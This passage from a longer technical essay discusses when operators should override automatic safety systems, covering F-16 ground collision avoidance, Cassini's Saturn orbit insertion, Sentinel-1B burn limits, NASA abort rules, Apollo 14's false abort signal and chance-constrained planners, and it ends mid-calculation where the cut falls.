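The Air Force began using Auto GCAS on F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official figure of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, up from 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in an earlier count that included a save in July 2020. *Auto GCAS*, from F-16 maker Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) has the most recent dated total, 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved. In 2012 the Air Force expected the system to save 14 F-16s over the remaining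 life of the fleet, so it is already close to that forecast.

These totals depend on someone judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. They also don't show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or how often pilots cancelled it. Still, the drop in accidents supports the totals. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with Auto GCAS had no controlled flight into terrain in more than eight years of use, whereas the Air Force lost between two and three F-16s a year this way from 1992 to 2004. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, Kevin Price, one of the laboratory's fighter specialists, describes the problem as "essentially solved" on the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 F-16s. His claim applies only to aircraft with the system installed and working.

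NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes two events in Taiwan that show why those conditions matter. Taiwan's F-16s did not yet have Auto GCAS because their older flight control computers could not run it without new hardware. In December 2025 a pilot passed out, and his aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before a wingman's repeated radio calls woke him. He landed safely. A month later another F-16 crashed into the sea. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming this crash on the missing system. Auto GCAS relies on data from the aircraft's mission computer, so even an installed system could not have acted if that computer had failed.

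Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* reports that a U.S. Navy EA-18G flew into terrain near Mount Rainier in October 2024, killing both crew members. The Navy had not yet fitted its EA-18Gs with an automatic ground collision avoidance system. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, it will now begin doing so.

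### Designing out nuisance activations

A pull-up can be a nuisance activation even if the ground really is ahead. Altunkaya and Özkol's standard for a good recovery is that the aircraft descends to a set buffer height above the ground but no lower, and that the system pulls up as hard as the aircraft safely can.

The recovery is rough because a gentler one would have to begin earlier. In the 2016 dive, a 3 g pull-up would have needed about 7,200 feet instead of 3,800 and would have had to start nearly four seconds sooner. A conscious pilot who intended to pull harder at a lower altitude would see the earlier pull-up as interference.

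The F-16 avoids early recoveries by predicting the whole path of a pull-up. Altunkaya and Özkol propose a method that needs less computation, based on a *control barrier function*, a measure of how far a system is from an unsafe state. Here it is the aircraft's height above the buffer:

b = aircraft altitude − (ground height + buffer height).

When b is zero, the aircraft has reached the buffer. The controller selects the pitch command (how fast to raise or lower the nose) that is closest to the pilot's own while keeping

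vertical acceleration + k₂ × vertical speed + k₁ × b ≥ 0,

where upward is positive and k₁ and k₂ are adjustable settings. High above the ground, b is large and the pilot's command passes through unchanged. In a steady dive, the controller begins to pull up when b falls below k₂/k₁ times the rate of descent. This ratio is a time in seconds, and a value that suits a shallow dive could be too short for a steep one. Altunkaya and Özkol therefore calculated the settings in advance for different combinations of pitch, bank and speed.

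The aircraft avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated dives with random starting conditions. Its lowest point averaged 100 metres, exactly the buffer height. In the one dive that ended in a crash, the aircraft started at 1,121 metres, travelling at about the speed of sound and pointing almost 65 degrees down. These results are promising, but all 850 dives took place over flat ground, and a separate trial used smooth, artificial hills. Real terrain, with errors in the map and the navigation, could be much harder.

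The design may also not suit a pilot who flies low on purpose. Its 100-metre buffer is about 328 feet, but Prosser flew at around 200 feet, where the controller would keep pushing him higher. A lower buffer would solve that problem but leave less room for error.

In another simulation, a conscious pilot kept trying to dive through the buffer. The controller pulled up each time and returned control when the danger had passed, but its commands switched rapidly back and forth. It did not let the pilot through the buffer, even though Altunkaya and Özkol say a system should let the pilot intervene. An aircraft with this controller would still need an override like the F-16's paddle switch, in case the map was wrong.

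### Moving the system to civil aircraft

The FAA VAIL Project is named after the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies civil aircraft in the United States. Its open-source design keeps the F-16's three requirements in the same order and bases both the code and its tests on them. This could help with certification because a reviewer could trace each part of the code to a stated purpose. The reviewer would still need convincing evidence that a system able to take control from the pilot would not cause crashes itself.

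Most civil aircraft can't climb as steeply as a fighter, but slower ones can turn more tightly. In the project's design for them, the system therefore compares at least three escapes: a straight climb, a climbing turn to the left and a climbing turn to the right. It would have to choose which escape to fly as well as when to start it, so it could go wrong in more ways.

Some civil pilots also fly low on purpose, for example to spray crops or drop water on fires, and they would probably switch off a system that kept pulling them away from their work. The system must also let pilots land. On the test F-16, it switched to standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear, but many light aircraft have wheels that are always down, so their designers will need another way to tell whether a plane is approaching a runway or a hillside.

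## Spacecraft: suspending safe mode and overriding an automatic abort

When the Cassini spacecraft reached Saturn in 2004, a radio signal from Earth took 84 minutes to get there. Its controllers therefore could not have cancelled an automatic response in time, unlike a fighter pilot, who has a few seconds to cancel an automatic recovery. The controllers had to decide beforehand which faults should interrupt the spacecraft's arrival.

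### What safe mode does

*Fault protection* is the hardware, software and procedures that detect faults on a spacecraft and respond to them. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes how it works at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages many of NASA's robotic missions. Software monitors compare measurements such as temperature and voltage with preset limits. A monitor may require several bad readings in a row, so that one stray reading doesn't set off a response. Some responses are small, such as switching from a failed radio to its spare.

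*Safe mode* is the general-purpose response to a fault. The spacecraft shuts off all non-essential equipment, turns to an angle at which it will neither overheat nor freeze, and switches to a low-gain antenna, which is slow but needs less accurate pointing. It also cancels the command sequence it was running. Then it waits for people on Earth to find the cause.

JPL's design guide *Fault Protection* (1995) recommends that a spacecraft be able to stay in safe mode for about two weeks. If protecting the hardware conflicts with communication, the hardware comes first, then the ability to receive commands, then the ability to send data. The spacecraft should handle a fault itself only if it's impractical for controllers to do so or if the fault needs action within two weeks.

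Cassini went into safe mode six times between its launch in 1997 and November 2010. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) attributes two of these events to operator errors and two to cosmic rays. The others came from an oversensitive software setting and a backup star sensor that was misaligned with the primary sensor. The event caused by the oversensitive setting looks like a nuisance activation.

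Recovery was slow partly because Cassini sent only 5 bits per second in safe mode, so a thousand bytes took about 27 minutes. JPL originally allowed two weeks for a recovery. This was too long once Cassini was orbiting Saturn, because each orbit needed three course corrections and a long delay could push the spacecraft off its planned path. Engineers therefore added a response that switched back to the main antenna an hour after safe mode began. This raised the rate to 1,896 bits per second, so a thousand bytes took about four seconds.

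How much a mission loses to a safe mode depends on what the spacecraft was about to do. According to The Planetary Society's *Update on Cassini's safing situation*, controllers had to work fast in September 2007 because one of the mission's biggest manoeuvres was due two days after the fault. In November 2010 the fault came nine days before a flyby of Titan, Saturn's largest moon. Full operations were unlikely to resume in time, according to JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*, but missing the flyby would have been a modest loss because Cassini had 53 more Titan flybys planned.

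### When safe mode is the greater danger

A spacecraft has only one chance to enter orbit around a distant planet. It arrives too fast for the planet's gravity to hold it, so it has to fire its engine against its direction of travel while it is close. If safe mode cancels the commands partway through, the engine stops and the spacecraft may fly past the planet, even if it is fully functional, with a working antenna and the ability to stay safe for another two weeks.

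This changes the break-even rule from the search drone. A drone that flies home can search again tomorrow, but a spacecraft that misses its planet has lost most of its value, even if nothing on board is broken. The possible loss from continuing, L, is therefore small compared with the value of success, V. If stopping meant certain failure, continuing would be the better choice even after a fault that left a one in ten chance that the burn would work and a nine in ten chance that the engine would explode.

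JPL has a general rule for such *critical events*, and gives orbit insertion as an example. Completing the event takes priority over the safety of the spacecraft until the event is over. Designers can follow this rule by disabling a response for the duration, or by letting the response run and making sure that the burn continues afterwards.

JPL recommends that each fault protection response have two on/off controls where applicable. The stored command sequence operates one, and controllers or other fault protection software operate the other. JPL aims to leave protections on for the whole mission to reduce the risk of having one in the wrong state. A naval crew can make this kind of error with battleshort by forgetting to turn it off. However, designers may disable a protection during a critical event so that a false alarm can't interrupt it.

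The alternative depends on how the software treats an interrupted sequence. In Morgan's account, a fault response can run alongside the commands in progress if it doesn't conflict with them. If it does conflict, an ordinary sequence stops and does not restart by itself, but a critical sequence waits for the response to finish and then continues. This lets the spacecraft replace a failed part during a critical event without abandoning the event.

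JPL also wants controllers to receive a monitor's output even when the monitor is disabled, so that they can still see when something is wrong. The fault lights on the Army's radar generator serve the same purpose when battleshort is on. At Saturn, though, controllers would have seen the warning too late to help.

### Cassini's arrival at Saturn

Cassini reached Saturn on 30 June 2004, California time, after travelling for almost seven years. It had to fire its main engine for 96 minutes to slow down by 626 metres per second, according to JPL's *Cassini Spacecraft At Saturn's Doorstep* (2004). Signals took 84 minutes to travel one way between Cassini and Earth, which gives the following timetable.

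| Minutes after ignition | At Saturn | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engine starts | Controllers have no news of it |
| 84 | The burn has 12 minutes left | The signal from ignition arrives |
| 96 | The burn ends | Controllers are seeing minute 12 |
| 168 | A command sent at minute 84 arrives | Controllers are seeing minute 84 |
| 180 | The burn ended 84 minutes ago | News of the end arrives |

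Even if a fault had occurred at ignition and controllers had responded instantly, their command would have reached the spacecraft 72 minutes after the burn was due to end. A command could have arrived during the burn only if the one-way delay had been under 48 minutes.

Controllers therefore had to make any override in advance. According to the *Cassini Saturn Orbit Insertion Timeline*, they activated the critical sequence eight days before the burn and began a quiet period with little other activity. The sequence began issuing its commands a little over a day before ignition. Julie Webster, the lead spacecraft engineer, told Spaceflight Now that her team had loaded its last command the weekend before.

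The team suspended Cassini's usual response to an emergency, which was to end the sequence, enter a safe state and wait for help. Robert Mitchell, the program manager, described the instruction as "Don't stop, keep going until you've put in all 96 minutes of burn."

Other protection stayed active. If the main engine shut down early, the computer would switch to a spare and complete the braking. This protected both the spacecraft and the mission, so the team had no reason to disable it. The team was willing to lose the observations planned for the burn, which project scientist Dennis Matson called "extra credit", even though Cassini would never again pass so close to Saturn on its planned tour. Five instruments were to be on while the engine fired, but their command sequence would stop if anything went wrong.

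The controllers also accepted that they would know very little during the burn. Cassini turned its main antenna dish forward as a shield against dust while crossing a gap in Saturn's rings, and a secondary antenna sent only a plain tone that let stations on Earth track the spacecraft. More data would have helped explain a failure afterwards, but no one could have used it to prevent the failure.

Mitchell described the choice as his team's, and JPL's general practice already supported it. In 2003, according to NASA, independent reviewers who knew the spacecraft and its software examined a planned demonstration of the orbit insertion to see whether the program was taking undue risks with it. The review covered the rehearsal, not the real burn, but it shows the kind of scrutiny that is possible when an override is planned in advance and that a pilot with five seconds left has no time for.

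Consent was also simpler than for a drone above a campsite, because nobody was aboard Cassini. The spacecraft carried Huygens, a European probe meant for Titan, so NASA was risking a partner's equipment as well as its own. But the European Space Agency (ESA) needed the burn to succeed as much as NASA did, since Huygens could not do its work if Cassini flew past Saturn.

CBS News reported that the engine started on time and cut off within a minute of the predicted time. The controllers in Pasadena saw these events only after they had happened.

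### Stopping the burn without entering safe mode

On many missions, an important manoeuvre can wait a week, so stopping it is reasonable. The problem is how much else safe mode shuts down. ESA's controllers had this problem when lowering the orbit of Sentinel-1B, a radar satellite whose radar had lost its power supply in December 2021. They wanted it low enough to fall back into the atmosphere within 25 years.

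*Expect the best, plan for the worst* (Sintes Arroyo, Gison and O'Connell, 2025) describes the campaign. The satellite's usual manoeuvring thrusters could fire only one at a time, so the team fired four other thrusters together, which had previously only controlled its attitude (the direction it points). The four wore out unevenly. When one is weaker than the rest, firing them together turns the satellite, and the reaction wheels that hold it steady have to spin faster to counter the turn. In July 2023 a wheel exceeded its speed limit during a burn and the satellite entered safe mode.

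Sentinel-1B was stable in safe mode, but it could not manoeuvre to avoid debris until it recovered, which typically took a full working day. Safe mode therefore delayed the mission and added a risk of collision, even as it reduced another safety risk.

The team had already designed a response for the end of the campaign, when the thrusters would run out of fuel at slightly different times. They adapted it to stop a burn before the satellite reached the limits that would trigger safe mode.

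| Measurement | Burn stops at | Safe mode begins at |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 250 radians per second | 385 radians per second |
| Attitude error | 0.01 radians (0.6°) | 0.1 radians (5.7°) |
| Rate error | 0.001 radians per second | 0.01 radians per second |

If a measurement passes a limit in the middle column, the software stops the burn, blocks any later burns already stored on board and switches the thrusters off. The satellite stays in its normal mode and can still manoeuvre. The old limits remain in place, so the satellite will still enter safe mode if stopping the burn doesn't solve the problem.

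The team needed several attempts to find suitable limits. Their first version monitored only the wheels. In a simulation of the July event, it stopped the burn after 389 seconds and avoided safe mode. But when they simulated the complete failure of one thruster, the satellite turned too far before any wheel reached its limit. Adding attitude limits at half or a fifth of the safe-mode values did not help, but limits at a tenth worked for the failure of any one of the four thrusters. The team did not simulate two thrusters failing together.

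In normal burns, attitude errors stayed at about a third of the new limit and rate errors at less than a fifth of theirs, which left a margin against nuisance activations despite the tight limits. The response stopped four burns between October and December 2023, 110 to 236 seconds after ignition, and the satellite did not enter safe mode after any of them.

Sintes Arroyo and colleagues count all four as safe modes prevented. That count may be slightly too high, because a satellite that has turned by 0.6 degrees won't necessarily go on to turn by 5.7. But the response was worthwhile even if some of those burns would have recovered without it. Cleaning up after it took one engineer and one communication pass of about ten minutes, while recovering from safe mode took at least four people and typically a working day. If the clean-up takes one person-hour and the recovery 32, stopping a burn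 saves staff time on average whenever the chance of safe mode is above about 3 per cent. This estimate leaves out the loss of the unfinished burn, which the team could repeat later.

A burn to avoid a collision can't wait, so the controllers could disable the new limits and let the burn continue unless it reached the old ones. They would accept a higher chance of safe mode in return for a better chance of avoiding the collision. Cassini's team gave up more protection because its burn had to be finished. In both cases, people changed the protection in advance because an interruption had become more dangerous than usual.

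Controllers have since used a similar response on another satellite, Sentinel-1C, while it was moving into its working orbit after its launch in December 2024.

### When a crew may block an abort

Ending a crewed mission early can save lives. NASA-STD-8719.29, NASA's (2023) standard for crewed spacecraft, defines an *abort* as a forced early return to Earth when failures or uncontrolled hazards make it too dangerous to continue. During a launch, the spacecraft must start an abort automatically if it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, because a person might be too slow. The crew and ground controllers must also be able to start one, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system. Two Soyuz crews survived catastrophic rocket failures because they had a robust abort system.

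Under requirement 4.4.2 of the standard, the crew must be able to override high-level automation by hand, including the automatic start of an abort, provided that the transition to manual control will not cause a catastrophic event. NASA counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or permanently disables someone on board, or if it destroys a major part of the spacecraft in a way that could do so.

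Designers don't have to provide a crew override when the handover itself would cause a disaster. For example, a spacecraft might be so unstable that it would tumble and break up if computer control lapsed for half a second. NASA makes a related exception for steering by hand during roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch. The rocket has to follow a narrow path there to avoid damage from heat and aerodynamic loads, and a pilot who can only copy the computer's instructions would add no benefit.

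The exception is less clear when the abort is correct. If the rocket really is about to explode and the crew block the escape because they believe the alarm is false, a narrow reading allows the override, since the explosion comes from the rocket and not from the change to manual control. On a broad reading, the system should refuse, because blocking the abort is what kills the crew. The broad reading sounds safer but is hard to implement, because a system that could reliably tell a true alarm from a false one would not raise false alarms, and the crew would have no need to override it. Designers can instead block the override in phases of flight where a mistake would almost certainly be fatal and allow it in others. NASA leaves this choice to each program and to its Technical Authorities, who oversee safety independently of the program's managers.

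NASA's standard requires crew control wherever it is needed for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort, so NASA clearly expects some aborts to be worth preventing. If designers can't use backups to guard against a potentially fatal hazard, they need agreement before the flight from the Technical Authorities and from the director of the Johnson Space Center, who accepts the risk on the crew's behalf.

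### What a second action costs

An operator could also override an abort by accident. NASA requires an operator to take at least two independent actions to override a software function, according to *SWE-134*, a handbook page on its software rules. The rule once covered only safety-critical software, but NASA later extended it to mission-critical software. An operator might press two separate buttons, or confirm an override on the screen and then enter a code. NASA recommends that the two actions use different kinds of input, such as a touchscreen and a physical button, or different windows or modes.

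A companion rule in the standard for crewed spacecraft requires the system to tolerate at least one inadvertent action without a catastrophe, even after any single failure on board. This matters because people make more mistakes when something has just broken. NASA's *HR-34*, the guidance on this rule, recommends that software ask operators to confirm critical commands, check that each command is safe in the spacecraft's present condition and warn operators of the command's effects. For example, it could warn that turning off one control system will end propulsion unless the other is active.

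Requiring two actions for an override protects well against accidental presses. If an astronaut has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting each control by accident during a flight, and the two accidents are independent, the chance of hitting both is 1 in a million. The second action adds very little protection when an astronaut wrongly believes the alarm is false, because the astronaut will press both controls on purpose. A warning about the consequences might help in that case, because it could change the astronaut's mind.

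But the astronaut needs time to read the warning. If reading it takes 2 seconds and each of the two actions takes 1.5 seconds, the whole process takes 5 seconds. That is half the countdown on the older DJI drone and as long as the F-16 test aircraft's warning before a recovery. It would be far too slow for an abort that must begin within a second of detecting a fault. NASA requires software to respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent a hazard, so an automatic abort can't simply wait for the crew to finish.

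A crew could shorten this delay by arming the override before a dangerous phase of flight, leaving a single press for the moment of decision. That would save several seconds, but one accidental press could trigger the override while it is armed. In one of NASA's examples, the operator must press two buttons in sequence within a set time, so no one could arm the override an hour ahead. The F-16's paddle switch avoids the delay because it needs only one deliberate press.

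### Apollo 14's false abort signal

In February 1971, the crew of Apollo 14's lander had time to prepare an override because the fault appeared a few hours before they were due to land. Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell were orbiting the Moon when controllers in Houston saw that the lander's computer was receiving an abort signal, although neither astronaut had pressed the abort button. The signal disappeared when the crew tapped the panel around the button and then came back, which suggested that a loose scrap of metal was touching the contacts inside the switch.

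The signal was harmless in orbit because the computer did not respond to the button until the descent engine was running. After that, the computer would have responded as if the crew had pressed the button, abandoning the landing and flying the lander back to orbit. The crew would almost certainly not have had another chance to land.

Engineers had about two hours to find a solution. They could not rewrite the program, which was in permanent memory, but the astronauts could use the keyboard to change some of the values it relied on. Don Eyles, a programmer at the Massachusetts laboratory that had written the software, noticed that the computer ignored the abort button if an abort program was already running. The crew could therefore enter the number of an abort program where the computer recorded which program was active. The computer would keep running the landing program but ignore the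 abort button.

This false entry also prevented the computer from increasing the engine's thrust automatically after ignition, so Shepard had to do it by hand. Mitchell then keyed in more commands to start the guidance, turn off the setting that let the button trigger an abort, and restore the correct program number. They could not have turned off the abort setting in advance because the computer turned it on again at ignition.

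The change also took away the crew's quickest way to abort. They could no longer rely on one press of the button to make the main computer return them to orbit. Instead, they would have had to call up an abort program on the keyboard or switch to the lander's separate backup guidance system. A delay of a few seconds could matter a great deal near the surface, though perhaps not high above the Moon.

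A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows why the trade-off was still attractive. Suppose the descent had a 20 per cent chance of a false abort signal and a 2 per cent chance of a real need to abort, in which case the slower method had a 5 per cent chance of killing the crew. The override would remove a 20 per cent chance of losing the landing and add a 0.1 per cent chance of losing the crew. On those two effects alone, someone who valued the crew's lives at more than 200 landings would reject it. But an unnecessary abort is also dangerous. If it had even a 1 per cent chance of killing the crew, preventing it would remove a 0.2 per cent risk of death, twice what the override added. The override would then make the crew safer as well as making the landing more likely.

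The crew did come close to needing an abort. The radar that measured the lander's height did not lock on to the surface at first, and mission rules called for an abort if it was still not working at about 10,000 feet. The radar started working after the crew reset its circuit breaker, and they landed safely.

JPL's 1995 design practice suggests another way to deal with such a switch. It calls for two independent detections before a severe response if a single faulty sensor could trigger that response by mistake. If the abort button had had a second set of contacts, and the computer had acted only when both sets closed, the scrap of metal would have been harmless and the crew could have aborted just as quickly. But a real abort would have been blocked if either set failed to close.

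Houston had the two hours only because the switch failed in orbit. If the metal had first touched the contacts a minute after ignition, the computer would have started the abort before anyone there could explain the signal.

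## Planners that let the operator set the acceptable chance of failure

Some planning software gives its users broader control over risk than the Apollo 14 crew got by blocking one signal from one button. Users enter the largest chance of failure they will accept, and the software then searches for the fastest or cheapest plan within that limit. An operator who wants to take more risk raises the limit and runs the planner again.

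Engineers call a limit on the chance of failure a *chance constraint*. Controllers applied one by hand as NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers approached Mars. They decided whether to correct the spacecraft's course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above a preset threshold, according to *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014). The threshold was 91 per cent for Spirit and 96 per cent for Opportunity, which meant accepting a 9 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of failure respectively.

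### How a planner divides the risk

Let J be the cost of a plan, such as its flight time or fuel, and let D be the operator's limit. The plan has N steps, and pᵢ is the chance that it fails at step i, for example by hitting an obstacle. P is the chance that it fails at one or more steps. The planner has to

minimise J, subject to P ≤ D.

P is hard to calculate because failures at different steps can be related. A gust that pushes a drone off course will probably leave it off course a second later. Many planners therefore use the *union bound*, also called Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one event happening is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

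P ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N.

This is true however the events are related. The planner can therefore give each step a share of the risk, dᵢ, and require that

pᵢ ≤ dᵢ at every step, and d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N ≤ D.

If every step stays within its share, P can't exceed the sum of the shares, which can't exceed D, so the whole plan meets the limit.

A step's share of the risk determines its safety margin. Suppose a drone's position error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Limiting the chance of hitting a wall at that step to 1 per cent requires a planned path at least 2.33 metres from the wall, and limiting it to 0.1 per cent requires at least 3.09 metres.

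The simplest division gives every step an equal share of the allowed risk. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) uses a racing car to show why this is wasteful. Driving close to the wall saves no time on a straight but shortens the route at a corner, so a good driver keeps a wide margin on the straights and takes the risk at the corner. Choosing the shares this way is called *risk allocation*.

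*Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) describes a planner that estimates the risk at each point on a route, then takes spare risk from points well below their share of the allowed risk and gives it to points that exceed theirs. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) has the controller choose the shares while the system is running.

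Ono, Williams and Blackmore compared equal and optimised shares on 100 simulated routes around a randomly placed obstacle, with D set to 1 per cent. Optimising the shares reduced the average cost by about 8 per cent. It also raised the actual chance of failure from 0.02 to 0.96 per cent, since equal shares left almost all of the permitted risk unused. The calculation took 55 seconds on average with optimised shares and less than half a second with equal ones.

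### A flight with three legs

Suppose a drone is carrying medicine to a camp cut off by flooding. Each leg of the flight has a slow option and a fast one. The figures are illustrative, and the percentages are chances of losing the drone.

| Leg | Slow option | Fast option |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | Around the shore: 10 min, 0.2% | Straight across: 8 min, 0.4% |
| Mountain | Around it: 20 min, 0.3% | Through a gorge: 8 min, 3.5% |
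| Approach | Around the tents: 6 min, 0.2% | Over the tents: 5 min, 1.5% |

If D is 1 per cent and each leg gets an equal share of 0.33 per cent, the drone has to use all three slow options and arrives in 36 minutes. The total risk is only 0.7 per cent, so the planner can move some of the unused allowance to the lake leg. The drone then flies straight across the lake and arrives in 34 minutes, at a total risk of 0.9 per cent.

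If D is 5 per cent, splitting it equally allows each leg a risk of 1.67 per cent, which still rules out the gorge, and the best time is 33 minutes. Giving most of the risk to the mountain leg lets the drone use the gorge and arrive in 22 minutes, at a total risk of 4.1 per cent. This plan differs from the best plan at 1 per cent only in the mountain leg. It is 12 minutes faster and adds 3.2 percentage points of risk.

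| Limit D | Fastest plan | Flight time | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | – | – |
| 1% | Across the lake, around the mountain, around the tents | 34 min | 0.9% |
| 3% | Across the lake, around the mountain, over the tents | 33 min | 2.2% |
| 5% | Across the lake, through the gorge, around the tents | 22 min | 4.1% |

At 0.5 per cent the planner finds no acceptable plan, so the operator has to accept more risk or cancel the flight. Raising the limit from 1 to 3 per cent saves one minute but sends the drone over people, and raising it to 5 per cent takes the drone away from them. An operator who thinks of D as a general setting for boldness would not expect either change.

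The planner also doesn't compare the value of that one minute with the added risk. It applies no penalty to risk below the limit, whereas under the break-even rule the minute would have to be worth at least 1.3 per cent of the loss from a crash.

### What higher limits bought in simulations

The same jumps occur in published tests. Ono, Williams and Blackmore simulated a vehicle crossing a room with an obstacle in it. With the permitted risk D at 0.1 per cent, the vehicle went the long way round, and its control effort measured 3.84. Raising D to 1 per cent reduced the effort by only 5 per cent, to 3.64. At 10 per cent, the vehicle took a narrow passage beside the wall, and the effort fell by a further two-thirds, to 1.21.

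Ono, Pavone and colleagues simulated a Mars landing on real terrain. The lander could correct its aim three times on the way down, and the planner tried to minimise how far the rover would then have to drive to visit a set of scientific targets.

| Limit D | Calculated risk of a failed landing | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.8 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.8 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.5 m |

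Between the first two rows, the best landing point moves to a different scientific target with fewer obstacles around it, which cuts the risk about sixtyfold and adds seven metres of driving. A mission manager who saw both rows would surely choose the safer site, but one who entered 1 per cent because it sounded reasonable would not know it existed.

The planner's calculations can also reveal such a bad trade-off. To keep the risk within D, this planner searches for a suitable penalty on failure, measured here in metres of driving. With D at 1 per cent, the penalty was about 725 metres, so the planner was choosing as if losing the lander were no worse than driving an extra 725 metres. An operator would learn more from seeing that figure next to the limit than from seeing the percentage alone.

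Ono, Williams and Blackmore also simulated a Japanese cargo spacecraft approaching the International Space Station. They set a limit of 0.5 per cent on the chance of leaving the zone where its laser navigation works, and another 0.5 per cent on the chance of missing a waypoint. Their planner's path used about 12 kilograms less fuel than a conventional approach path. However, the conventional path had less than a one in a million chance of either failure, while the new one had chances of 0.24 and 0.29 per cent. Neither failure necessarily means a collision, but probably no one running a space station would accept the added risk to save 12 kilograms of fuel.

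A planner can instead assign a penalty to failure and set no limit on the risk. Ono, Williams and Blackmore also tested this, and found that the resulting risk depended heavily on where the obstacle was. With one penalty, the chance of a collision ranged from 10 to 100 per cent, because on some maps the planner scored driving through the obstacle as better than going round it. A limit prevents that, and could be combined with a realistic penalty for whatever risk remains below it.

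Sometimes a better planner can reduce the risk with little sacrifice in performance. *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* (2026) reports numerical and hardware experiments with a planner for robots on the Moon and planets. When the software first found a path without regard to risk and then refined it, the refinement reduced the risk of collision by about 69 per cent. Considering risk from the start gave an initial path with about 97 per cent less risk and a comparable control cost. These reductions are relative, so the remaining risk depends on the original risk. A 97 per cent cut leaves 0.9 per cent if the risk was 30 per cent, and 0.03 per cent if it was 1 per cent.

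### Raising a limit or blocking an action

Battleshort removes a set of protections and leaves the crew to handle the consequences. Raising D, the acceptable chance of failure, from 1 to 5 per cent keeps the protections in place but allows smaller margins where they save the most. The medicine drone still goes around the tents, and if the wind changes, the planner can look for a new route within the same limit.

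Setting a limit also records how much risk the operator accepted. When a pilot cancels a drone's return, a log may show that they pressed the button but not how much danger they thought they were accepting. If the pilot instead raises the limit from 1 to 5 per cent, someone can check that change against the pilot's authority. A fire service could let pilots set limits up to 1 per cent and require an incident commander to approve anything higher.

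A higher limit makes sense when the operator values the mission more than usual. It is a poor way to handle a landing place missing from the map, which the operator should add instead. It is also a poor way to handle a faulty sensor, because the planner would still calculate the risks from bad data.

Raising a limit also takes time. Ono, Williams and Blackmore's planner took 1 to 6.5 minutes to plan simulated air taxi flights, so they assumed that passengers would use it before take-off. Controllers have to decide in advance anyway for a Mars landing, as at Saturn, because of the signal delay.

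The operator also has to understand what the number means. A limit of 5 per cent allows the loss of one drone in 20. Stating it as "one in 20" may make it easier to grasp, but the operator cannot tell from either version that the drone will enter the gorge. The planner could instead run at several limits and list the plans, as in the table for the medicine flight, though the way it presents their predicted outcomes may affect which plan people choose.

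*Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) describes a system that uses risk thresholds to decide when to involve a person. In its example, drones and ground robots scout a safe route for a relief convoy after an earthquake. The operator sets a risk threshold for each part of the mission, and the system monitors the risks as reports come in. If a risk might exceed its threshold, the system can ask the operator to step in, and the operator can override that part of the plan without changing the rest. Bush and Wang were still designing and building this component when they wrote, so they had no evidence of how well operators would use it.

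Some planners also restrict how much risk a person can accept. The one by Ono, Williams and Blackmore needs D to be at most 50 per cent for its mathematics to work, and they argue that users would not typically accept more than that. That limit is reasonable for an air taxi, but a rescue team might be right to send a drone on a flight it will probably not survive if a life depends on it. To use this planner, the team would have to remove the constraint on losing the drone.

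### When the probabilities are wrong

A limit of 1 per cent only means that the chance of failure is at most 1 per cent according to the planner's model. Ono, Williams and Blackmore assume that disturbances such as wind follow a bell curve of known width. They tested one set of plans in ten million simulated runs, and plans with limits of 10, 0.1 and 0.001 per cent failed in 9.53, 0.0964 and 0.00095 per cent of runs. The agreement is close, but it mainly confirms the calculation and can't show that real wind behaves like the model.

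Tight risk limits are the most sensitive to underestimated position errors. If the real errors are 1.5 times as large as the model assumes, a margin meant to keep the risk at 5 per cent gives about 14 per cent, nearly three times the intended risk. A margin meant for 0.1 per cent gives about 2 per cent, or 20 times the intended risk.

*Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) plans for a whole family of possible probability distributions, so the operator's limit on the chance of failure holds even if the true distribution is the worst in the family. The resulting route is usually longer. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) measures the errors in a robot's safety predictions and uses them to set safety margins that adjust to the situation. In experiments with robots moving among people,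 this significantly reduced collisions compared with other methods. It should work best where people behave much as they did when the errors were measured, which they may not do in an emergency.

The map in Bush and Wang's system stores an estimated chance of crossing each square safely and a measure of confidence in that estimate. The scouts go where more information would help the most. An operator could then send a drone to look at a bridge before deciding whether to accept the risk of crossing it.

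A planner can also miss danger between the moments it checks. The air taxi simulations used one-minute steps and a top speed of 250 metres per second, so an aircraft could travel 15 kilometres between checks. *Chance-Constrained Control for Safe Spacecraft Autonomy* (2024) notes the same weakness in its own method. Shorter steps or wider margins reduce the problem, and other methods apply the limit continuously.

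### When the union bound is too cautious

The union bound errs in the safe direction, and often only slightly. If each risk in the medicine flight is the chance of losing the drone on a leg it has reached, the exact total for the gorge route is

1 − (0.996 × 0.965 × 0.998) ≈ 4.08 per cent,

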